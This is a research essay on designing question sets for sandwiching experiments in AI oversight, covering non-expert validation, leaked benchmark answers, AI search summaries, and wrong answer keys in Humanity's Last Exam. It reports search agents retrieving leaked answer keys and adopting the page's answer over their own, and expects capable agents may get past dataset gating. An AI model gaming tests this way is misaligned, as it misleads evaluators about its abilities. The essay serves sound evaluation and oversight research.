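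Non-experts can fail in different ways when an answer is hard to find and when it is hard to understand. Lee and colleagues gave 60 of their questions to four native Korean speakers, who could use search engines but not AI tools and had 30 minutes for each question. They answered 9 correctly and 7 incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44, so they usually knew that they had not found the answer. The web-only novices in the biology study were more often wrong without knowing it. When they reported complete confidence, they averaged only about 35% across the tests. People who can't understand what they have found may also be unable to tell that they have misunderstood it. Multiple-choice questions with compulsory answers don't show this difference, because a validator who found nothing and one who misread a good source both have to choose an option. Organisers could partly distinguish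 the two by asking validators to rate their confidence and note what they found.

As a more direct check, the organisers could give a second group of non-experts the relevant documents without the answer. If that group does much better than the group that had to search, the question was difficult mostly because the documents were hard to find. If it does no better, the question is hard to understand even with the documents. *SciPredict* (2026), a set of questions about the outcomes of scientific experiments, used a similar design with experts, who answered each question first unaided and then after reading selected background material.

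The study by Zhang and colleagues unintentionally provides similar evidence. For one long virology task, every participant received the scientific paper on which the task was based. Those with only the web scored 58.2%, and those with language models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the only one of the study's eight test sets on which the models did not help, and the researchers suspect the reason is that participants could read the paper instead of searching the literature. However, the participants had scientific or technical backgrounds, and nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the result can't show how much the paper helped.

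A BrowseComp question can thus pass a strict non-expert test and still be a poor choice for sandwiching. A model that supplies a link removes most of the difficulty, so an oversight method of just following links will look excellent. There is also no obvious expert to compare the historian with, because no profession prepares people to answer a question about the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection.

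### Would more time have helped?

A critic of GPQA's test could say it shows only that non-experts fail when they spend 35 minutes on a question. Chemists learn from books and lectures, many of which are open to anyone, so a physicist with a free month could presumably learn enough to answer many of the questions. The claim that non-experts cannot answer them is therefore an exaggeration.

BrowseComp partly supports the critic. Its question writers made a question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes, yet people given two hours solved almost three in ten. Whether those questions resist a human searcher therefore depends on the time limit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own human test also doesn't measure what people could do with unlimited time.

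The best reply is that real overseers have limited time too. Somebody who has to judge dozens of answers a week cannot study each one for a month, and an oversight method is useful if it lets her judge them in the time she has. An experiment needs to show that she could not have found the answer in that time without help, so the time limit is part of the claim. If validators fail after 35 minutes and participants in the experiment then get three hours with a model, some of the participants' improvement may come from the extra time. The validators need at least as long as the participants, or the experiment needs a group that works for three hours without the model.

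The reply works less well for an overseer who stays in one field. A historian who judges chemistry answers every day for a year will learn some chemistry, and what she learns from one answer will help her judge the next. An organisation with a single very important decision to make could also pay for the month of study. A half-hour test is not much evidence of how well either would judge answers.

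Researchers can measure how much extra time helps over a few hours. Zhang and colleagues asked for a best guess every 30 minutes and found that the scores of people without AI stayed largely flat. Another half hour therefore seems unlikely to have made much difference on the virology questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers and participants could stop after a whole interval without progress. It also doesn't show what a month of study would do. Still, flat scores over 90 minutes answer the critic better than a single score at 35 minutes, because they suggest that the searchers were stuck rather than merely interrupted.

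### What a protocol should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a minimum for human baselines: the time that participants had and the resources they could use. A set that claims to be search-resistant needs more than that, because readers have to decide whether the claim covers their own overseers:

- **The searchers.** Organisers should give their number, degrees and fields, and the rule that decided who counted as an outsider for each question. *SciPredict* reports degrees, fields and countries for its human participants and explains how the researchers matched them to questions. The same information is just as useful when the aim is to keep people away from their own fields.
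- **The tools.** This includes journal access, help from other people, AI-written search summaries and the means of enforcing any ban.
- **The time.** Readers need the limit, the spread of times that people actually spent and, if possible, the score at several points along the way.
- **The pay.** A base rate and the size of any bonus show whether the searchers had a reason to continue after the first failed search.
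- **The search itself.** *MERRIN* (2026), a set of web-research questions, had its human participants record the number of queries they made and every resource they opened, and mark whether each resource was relevant. With such a log, organisers can see whether a validator failed with the right page open.
- **The results before and after selection.** Organisers should publish how many questions had zero, one, two or three correct non-expert answers, along with the rule for keeping a question. They should then give the score of new non-experts on the finished set, marked in the same way as the experts' score.

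## Do questions stay search-resistant once they are published and search includes AI?

GPQA's non-experts tried the questions before the set was public, so no search could lead them to its answer key. Anyone who repeats the test now may find the questions and answers online, or may use a search engine that answers the question itself instead of listing pages. Either change could let a historian get a chemistry question right without understanding any more chemistry.

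### Answer keys on the open web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation company Scale AI, studies what happens when an AI agent searches the web during a test and retrieves a page derived from that test. A search agent can find the answers this way even if its training ended before the test existed, which adds to the older worry that models see published answers in training.

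They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of 4,326 short factual questions). They then checked the web addresses the agents had retrieved for copies of the three sets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

| Set | Attempts in which the agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy |
|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2%, depending on the agent |
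| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2%, depending on the agent |

In some of the logs, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one on the page and gave the page's answer. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, leaked copies raised the overall HLE score by about half a point (3.4% of 15). That is a small increase, but neighbouring models on HLE's ranking can be only a point or two apart.

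The 3% figure covers one company's agents and one website in mid-2025. The researchers checked only each page's address, so they could have counted pages that didn't show the question, and they missed copies on other sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Another experiment suggests that Hugging Face is not the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages dated before each set's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA dropped, as they would if later pages had helped. This is weak evidence because the date filter relies on incomplete page data.

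In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the contents of the retrieved pages as well as their addresses. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). Old exam questions have had years to spread across revision websites. The agent found such a page for only three of the 149 HLE questions.

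Their headline figure is that contamination can inflate scores on those same HLE questions by up to 4%. That seems too high, because three leaked answers out of 149 can add at most two points. The figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no test-related web address turned up (20.8%), but the two groups may differ in difficulty.

A high leak rate doesn't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it hardly needed the pages. The Perplexity agents also scored about the same on GPQA with search switched off, and Han and colleagues conclude that models can answer most GPQA questions from what they already know.

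The historian, by contrast, cannot answer the questions alone, so nearly every leaked page she opens could turn a wrong answer into a right one. In the novice study from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues report that a few participants found questions from HLE and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting HLE data early. For LAB-Bench, where participants could find few of the questions, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

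### Passwords, marker strings and private questions

A password-protected file stops automated collection, because a program that gathers web pages for a search engine or a training dataset gets only scrambled text. But anyone who has the password can post the questions somewhere else. Gating, where users must request access before they can download a set, has the same weakness. HLE and GPQA are both gated on Hugging Face, but the Perplexity agents found ungated copies that other users had uploaded. Han and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may get past simple gating or encryption on their own.

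A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that organisers put in every file of the set. AI developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This protects against training on the answers, provided that developers check and that every copy includes the string. Han's team found copies of HLE and GPQA from which the uploader had cut it. The string doesn't stop a live search from finding the answers, because the page stays readable.

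Organisers can also keep some questions private, as FrontierScience and HLE do. This is the only one of the three safeguards that keeps the answers out of both training data and search results. It also helps detect leaks, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably been exposed to the public ones. However, outsiders can't check private questions. Twitter users found the fault in GPQA's quantum computing question only because they could read it. Private questions can also leak as they are used, since each participant who pastes one into a search box or chatbot gives the company behind it a copy, and researchers who publish their search logs can spread the questions further.

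For a sandwiching experiment, keeping the question set private is probably worth the drawbacks. The experiment needs a few hundred questions and a few dozen participants, who can sign an agreement not to share the questions, whereas a public benchmark has to be available to every laboratory that wants to compare models.

Another option is to limit what people and AI agents can search. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents. Researchers could give human participants a similar collection, made up of pages saved before the question set was published. It would have to be large, because people who fail with a small library might have succeeded on the open web. It would also have to exclude the sources the questions were drawn from. One commercial agent, Valyu, appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It opened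 no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### When the search engine answers

Google began placing AI-written summaries above some of its search results in 2024, the year after GPQA came out. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults and found that 58% made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced a summary. According to TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*, summaries appeared in 18% of the 68,879 searches in the data. Many people who saw a summary seem to have stopped there, since they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% for people who did not see one, and on a link inside the summary in only 1%.

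Chatbot use has grown too. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a 2026 Pew survey that found 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. None of these figures measures how often a search engine answers graduate-level chemistry questions, or how often its answers are right. But a historian told to "use the web" today will often see a language model's output without looking for it, so a validation run from before 2024 is weak evidence of how well she would do.

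The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The ten people who took its written tests alternated between two conditions from one task to the next. In one they had only the web, and in the other they also had a choice of language models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on long coding and virology tasks, each in one condition only. Across all eight test sets, and after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with the web to over 17% with models. (The study's summary describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about three and a half.)

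Novices' score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% with a browser to 27.7% with AI models, above the experts' 22.2%. On the companion test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the experts' 31.0%. Someone who only reads an AI summary above the search results would presumably gain less than these participants, who could question several strong models for an hour and a half.

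Leaked answers may partly explain one result. On HLE, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, and the researchers suggest that people add particular value on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 HLE questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers. Some participants had found HLE questions online, and getting one or two answers that way would be enough to account for the advantage.

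### A dated list of tools

Because "web access" now often includes AI, a study needs to list the tools it forbids as well as those it permits, and give the dates of the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial, is a good model. Its internet-only group could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging apps. The dates matter because the tools change quickly. During the trial's eight weeks, two new models came out and were added to the list for the group allowed to use AI.

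In a sandwiching experiment, help from a model is the treatment. Suppose non-experts score 34% with ordinary web pages and 70% with a model and some oversight method, a gain of 36 points. If AI summaries in the search results raise the unaided score to 55%, the measured gain falls to 15 points, even though the method works as well as before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every study state which AI system it tests, on which people, and compared with what. Calling a baseline unaided when AI summaries were switched on would misstate the comparison.

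Real overseers will have AI in their search engines, so an oversight method that beats only AI-free search may offer them nothing new. This calls for adding a third group that uses chatbots and AI summaries freely, while keeping the AI-free baseline. The third group shows what people achieve without the oversight method, so the method has to beat it to be useful. The AI-free group is still needed to show that the questions are too hard for the participants to answer with ordinary search.

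### Checking for undisclosed use

Some study participants use AI against the rules, but estimates of how many vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran short surveys with 250 people and logged their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research, and in over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes another Prolific study, in which 45% of participants showed possible signs of AI use. Copying and pasting can have innocent explanations, so that figure is closer to an upper limit. Neither study could confirm who had used a model.

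Researchers can easily miss AI-generated answers, too. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had overlooked them.

Logs of typing and pasting work best when people write something. A validator on a multiple-choice question only clicks an option, and could get the answer from a phone that software on the study's computer cannot monitor. Organisers can require a short written explanation and check it against the validator's search log. They can also use supervised rooms and computers supplied for the study. Hong and colleagues did this, with firewalls on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group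 still reported occasional AI use in an exit survey. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. A question about AI use is easy to add, particularly if the answer has no effect on pay, but it identifies only people willing to admit it.

Wrong answers can also suggest that a validator copied from a chatbot. Organisers can put the questions to popular chatbots and record their wrong answers. If a chatbot gets 20 four-option questions wrong, a person guessing at random will match its answers on about five of them, and on 12 or more only about once in a thousand times. A validator who matches it on 15 has probably been copying. But people and chatbots both pick tempting distractors more often than chance, so it is fairer to compare a validator's matches with those of supervised validators than with random guessing.

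A few participants secretly using a chatbot would change the average only slightly. If honest non-experts score 34% and a person with a chatbot scores 90%, four secret users among 76 people would raise the average to about 37%. At the rate of use that Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, the average would be about 79% and could no longer serve as a baseline for people working without AI.

Secret chatbot use also changes which questions enter a set. If all three non-experts paste a question into the same chatbot, the organisers will keep it only when the chatbot gets it wrong. They will believe they have selected questions that people cannot answer by searching the web, but they will have selected questions that a model gets wrong. HLE's organisers selected for model failure on purpose.

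## What happens when only the questions that models fail are kept?

A model-failure filter keeps a question only if current AI models answer it wrongly. It is inexpensive to run and keeps organisers from publishing a set that models can already solve. However, if the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer can be marked as a failure, and the filter does not distinguish this from a real mistake.

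### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

HLE is the best-known set built this way. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. Each contributor submitted a question, an answer and a written solution. Several models then answered the question, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the contributor's. Text-only questions were tested on six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of OpenAI's o1. If a question asked for an exact answer, every model had to answer it incorrectly. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

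Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and contributors revised their work in response. About 6,000 candidates remained, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private.

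The $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

HLE reviewers were told to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, with an estimated three to five minutes per review. They did not have to verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. GPQA's expert validators answered questions without seeing the proposed answers, but an HLE reviewer could easily approve a wrong answer that looked plausible. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. After the release, they invited the public to report errors and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

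The pipeline also doesn't test the questions on human non-experts. Reviewers rejected questions that they could answer with a simple web search. Later, the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find. For a sandwiching experiment, these checks provide only indirect evidence that the historian would fail.

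A model that fails a question once may answer it correctly on another run, so some questions got in because a model had an unlucky run. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished set and o1 scored 8.0%, although both had already failed nearly all of its questions. But Grok 2, which was not used to filter the questions, scored only 3.0%. The questions were evidently hard for models in general, or had wrong answer keys, which lower every model's score.

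### Why wrong keys survive

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong answer keys. The models solve 80% of the 950 valid questions, so the filter keeps the other 190. If no model matches a wrong key, the filter also keeps all 50 bad questions. The bad questions then make up 50 of the 240 that remain, or 21%.

More generally, let *e* be the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and *s* the share of valid questions that the models solve. Then

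error rate after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The top line is the bad questions, which all survive. The bottom line adds the valid questions that the models could not solve. With *e* fixed at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Valid questions that models solve | Wrong keys after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
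| 99% | 84% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row. As models improve, the filter discards more of the valid questions and none of the bad ones, until most of the remaining questions are bad. Adding models to the filter has the same effect, because one correct answer from any of them can remove a question. Contributors can respond by writing harder questions, which lowers *s*, but they are more likely to make mistakes on those, so *e* may also rise.

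The assumption that models never match a wrong key is too strict, because they can match one by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's writer. If models match a share *m* of the wrong keys and a share *s* of the sound ones, the filter multiplies the odds that a question has a wrong key by (1 − m)/(1 − s). With *m* at 20% and *s* at 80%, the odds rise fourfold instead of fivefold, and the error rate after filtering is 17% instead of 21%. The filter stops concentrating errors only if models match wrong keys as often as they match sound ones.

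About 19% of contributors' attempts at writing HLE questions got past the models. If every attempt with a wrong answer key got through, an error rate of 3% among all attempts would have become about 16% among those that got through, and 5.4% would have become 29%. The calculation is rough because one question could account for several attempts and reviewers later removed some of the errors. But it shows that HLE could have ended up with many wrong keys without contributors being careless.

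Repeated attempts can also create new errors. A contributor whose question the models solve can change it and try again. Phan and colleagues encouraged this when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as adding more answer choices. The models can start to fail either because the question is harder or because it has become ambiguous, so the contributor may not notice the ambiguity. FutureHouse's researchers believe that the filter led to many "gotcha" questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them.

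### How many HLE answers are wrong?

FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent specialists and Crow, its own AI agent for searching the scientific literature (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 percentage points) and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of the questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

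HLE's organisers had run two audits before the release, each on 300 questions. They used the first to identify common kinds of imprecise question, then removed or revised similar ones. The second, on a new sample, gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set, with a margin of error of about four percentage points for a sample of that size. After FutureHouse published its findings, Phan and colleagues reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. They report that the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

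The same question can count as wrong in one audit and acceptable in another, as with one that FutureHouse criticised. It asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objects that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is unreactive enough to count as noble. Papers on the Earth's noble gases, including some from 2002, don't list it. Oganesson atoms also decay in about a millisecond, so for almost all of 2002 there was probably none on Earth.

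The contributor could reply that chemists call a column of the periodic table the "noble gases" and that oganesson is in it. A specialist working alone would probably flag the question, and a literature search would turn up evidence against the answer key. A panel that heard the contributor's reply might accept the question. A model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, is marked wrong, which counts toward keeping the question.

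The organisers' audits included rebuttals from the original authors. This is fair to contributors, who may know something the reviewers missed, but it also lets reviewers concede too easily, as GPQA's validators may have done. Some of the gap may come from differences in the samples, because the organisers' review included health questions and FutureHouse's covered text-only questions.

Phan and colleagues give several reasons for requiring more than one dissenter. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. FutureHouse may also have missed a paper when it audited a question about what adult snakeflies eat. The answer given is "nectar", and the contributor says that several papers have recorded this, but FutureHouse found none. Phan and colleagues also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily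 check.

These are good reasons not to call such an answer key wrong, but much weaker reasons to use the question for sandwiching, which needs questions that other specialists can answer.

Their argument about multiple-choice questions is less convincing. They say that contributors sometimes asked for the most *plausible* option, and that reviewers should judge the options against each other. But HLE's own reviewers were told to look for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", so a specialist who rejects every option by that standard has found a real fault.

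These percentages, like GPQA's expert agreement, are not counts of wrong keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found 16 incorrect or unphysical answers among 99 physics questions, close to the organisers' overall rate. A reasonable working estimate for ranking models is 15% to 18%, but the figures of 25% to 29% are more relevant to sandwiching, where disagreement among specialists is a problem even if the key is right. Phan and colleagues have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

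### What changed when Alibaba corrected the set

The largest revision so far is *HLE-Verified*, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, and several models attempted each question repeatedly. Alibaba's own experts weighed all the evidence and passed 668 questions without changes.

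In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs that kept each question's original purpose. Models generated further repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers fairly objectively.

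Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer key. Some changed only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score, so Zhai and colleagues report separate results for text-only items whose question or answer changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five attempts and rounded. The last column is estimated from the other figures.

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, revised | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | All other questions (estimate) |
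|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 14 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 | 38 | 14 | 48 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 | 24 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 percentage points overall and 30 to 40 on the changed questions, although DeepSeek's overall gain in their table is 11.5. The company also makes the Qwen models and could benefit from a more lenient test, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

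If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives an estimate of the share of questions that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies a share of 26%. The estimates from most of the other models are nearly the same, and the full range is 24% to 29%.

So about a quarter of the text-only questions had their question or answer changed, compared with the 46% you get by dividing 1,143 by 2,500. Some of these changes were minor. In computer science, for example, 95% of the faults in question wording were problems of notation or formatting. But the quarter leaves out any wrong answer keys among the 689 uncertain questions.

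The derivation above assumes that models never match a wrong key. That assumption is not far off for the changed questions, because models got only 8% to 20% of them right under the original keys, and some of those questions had faults too small to affect the answer.

The table also fits the derivation in another way. Every model did better on the corrected questions than on the rest, and the weaker models did much better. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and about 24% on the others. A valid question had to be hard for models to get into HLE, but an easy question could get in if its answer key was wrong. One corrected question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye, and asked where in the brain the damage was. The key gave the reticular formation, but under standard neuroanatomy the answer is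 the midbrain, where the nerve begins, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

### Are the keys moving towards the models' answers?

A less reassuring explanation for the same pattern could be that reviewers tended to replace a disputed answer key with whatever most models said. Models would then also do unusually well on the corrected questions, and weaker models would catch up with stronger ones. The scores alone are not enough to separate this effect from that of the filter.

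As precautions, Zhai and colleagues treated models' answers as supporting evidence, did not accept agreement between models as proof and left the final decision to experts. But the published prompts show that the model proposing a repair could read earlier models' responses, so its proposals were not independent of them. The experts then had to choose among fluent arguments on very difficult questions. An expert outside his speciality is in much the same position as the historian, and Recchia and colleagues found that people can become more confident in a model's wrong answer after researching it.

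If models influence which questions an expert reviews, the review will introduce some bias even if the expert makes no mistakes. In Alibaba's procedure, repeated failure by strong models could trigger another review. A wrong answer key would not trigger one if the models gave the same wrong answer. Reviewers would therefore correct errors that lowered the models' scores but miss some that raised them, so scores would rise more than they should. Specialists screened every question in the first stage, which reduces this problem only if they didn't make the same mistakes as the models.

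One of Alibaba's own examples shows that a correction can be hard to judge. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was less than 1, because the model runs different calculations on the graphics chip in each role and gets slightly different numbers. Alibaba's experts changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well see the original result. If the contributor was asking about practice, the correction replaced hands-on knowledge with the textbook answer a model would likely give.

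Hiding the models' answers from the reviewer is not enough if the reviewer is also an AI. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing other models' answers. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined each objection. All twelve tested models had failed 94 of the audited questions, with at least eight giving the same answer on each. The second reviewer still rejected the key on 59 of these, and in 45 cases its own answer matched the one most of the models had given.

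This could mean that the models had found dozens of errors in the answer key, or that AI reviewers make the same mistakes as other models because they learned from similar texts. The paper releases the disputed questions for clinicians to review, and their verdicts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a small study in statistics, used model failures to select questions for human review rather than to reject them automatically. Researchers flagged multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly, then checked them by hand against the original exam materials. They found two questions with wrong answer keys in a 28-question high-school exam and none in two other exams. They kept the remaining flagged questions, which were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions.

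Alibaba's corrections may have pulled some answer keys towards the models' answers, but this bias probably doesn't explain most of the corrections. HLE's organisers, who had little reason to exaggerate, found disagreement on 15.4% of the public set, and FutureHouse found published evidence against many answers. To measure the bias directly, researchers could take questions with well-established answers and give them wrong keys, half of which would match the models' most common wrong answer. If reviewers caught far fewer of the matching keys than of the others, the procedure would be pulling keys towards the models' answers.

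### What the filter saves

The filter's main advantage is that it saves experts' time. At HLE, about 57,000 attempts never reached a reviewer. Reviewing each one once would have taken 4,750 hours at five minutes per attempt. That would have cost about $475,000 at GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, nearly as much as HLE's prize fund. The real saving was smaller, since many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, but few projects could afford even part of that.

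Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps a set useful for longer. If models had solved 80% of the valid submissions and the organisers had published them all, later models would have had little room to improve. Instead, the best models that Phan and colleagues tested before the release scored between 8% and about 13%. GPT-5 later reached 25%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 40%. Wrong answer keys account for some of the questions that models still miss, but wrong keys alone can't explain a rise from 8% to 40%, so HLE clearly contained many valid questions that the earlier models couldn't solve.

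A laboratory tracking progress at the frontier can therefore reasonably use the filter and accept some errors. The case for using it is weaker in oversight research, where a wrong answer key can make a correct judgement count as a failure.

### Building a set with fewer wrong keys

Organisers can have experts check every answer before the models see the questions. Checking first doesn't change the final error rate if reviewers simply drop the bad questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong keys, suppose models solve 95% of the valid questions and expert checks catch 90% of the errors. Either order leaves about 5 bad questions among 52 or 53, an error rate of just under 10%. But if two blind expert checks cost $50 per question, checking all 1,000 questions first costs $50,000, while checking only the 97 or 98 that models fail costs about $4,900.

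The order of checking and filtering does matter if reviewers correct keys instead of dropping questions. A question whose key is corrected after filtering has never been filtered with its right answer, and the models in Alibaba's test solved roughly half of such questions. Checking first avoids this. A cheaper alternative is to filter first, check the survivors strictly and then filter the corrected questions again. In that case, the experts shouldn't know which questions the models failed, which organisers can hide by mixing in some that the models solved.

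Organisers can't pay for correctness directly, but they can pay for agreement among specialists as an approximation. They could withhold part of a contributor's payment until two specialists have reached the answer without seeing it, which would give contributors a reason to check their work before submitting it. They could also pay anyone who demonstrates an error, routinely during the review as well as after the release.

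**Filtering on non-expert failure** also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, but it raises their share far less than filtering on model failure does, because non-experts fail most of the valid questions too. If a question passes when at most one of three non-experts answers it correctly, and each has a 34% chance of answering a valid question correctly, then 73% of valid questions pass. Even if every question with a wrong key passed, an initial error rate of 5% would rise to only 6.7%, compared with 21% for a filter using models that solve 80% of the valid questions. The problem also doesn't grow as models improve, provided that the non-experts don't use them. However, this filter costs more, and models may already be able to solve much of the finished set.

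**The set should include some questions that models pass.** Sandwiching needs them in any case. If the model fails every question, the historian can catch every mistake by always rejecting its answer. A method that only makes her more suspicious will then look excellent, even if she can't tell a good argument from a bad one. If the model is right half the time, always accepting and always rejecting both score 50%, so she has to tell right answers from wrong ones to do better.

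As models have improved, they have answered more of HLE's questions correctly, but the questions with wrong answer keys remain among their apparent failures. If 15% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches them, those questions make up a quarter of its apparent failures when it scores 40% and half when it scores 70%. Researchers who use HLE with a strong model should therefore have specialists recheck the questions it fails before using them to score anyone's judgement.

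## Should the questions be multiple-choice or free-response?

GPQA's questions have four options, while most HLE questions ask for a short answer. Multiple choice is easier to score because nobody has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. But the options also contain information that can help non-experts. A historian, for example, can sometimes use them to pick the right product of a chemical reaction that she could not have worked out herself.

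### What the options give away

A non-expert can guess at a multiple-choice question, because one of the four options must be right. She can also rule out options. If she remembers that reactions neither create nor destroy atoms, she can reject a product with too many carbon atoms without knowing what the reaction does. In a mathematical question, she can put each option into the equation instead of solving it. The first expert validator of GPQA's quantum computing question said he could have found the answer in a similar way.

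The wording of the options can also hint at the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, and each of the nine distractors lists three.

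Guessing is the easiest of these to correct for. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest among four options, their expected score is p = k + (1 − k) × 0.25. Solving for *k* gives

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75.

GPQA's questions have four options, so a score can be corrected for guessing by subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75. This lowers the non-experts' score from 34% to 12% and the experts' from 65% to 53%, and the gap between the groups grows from 31 points to 41. For a question with *n* options, 1/n replaces 0.25 and 1 − 1/n replaces 0.75.

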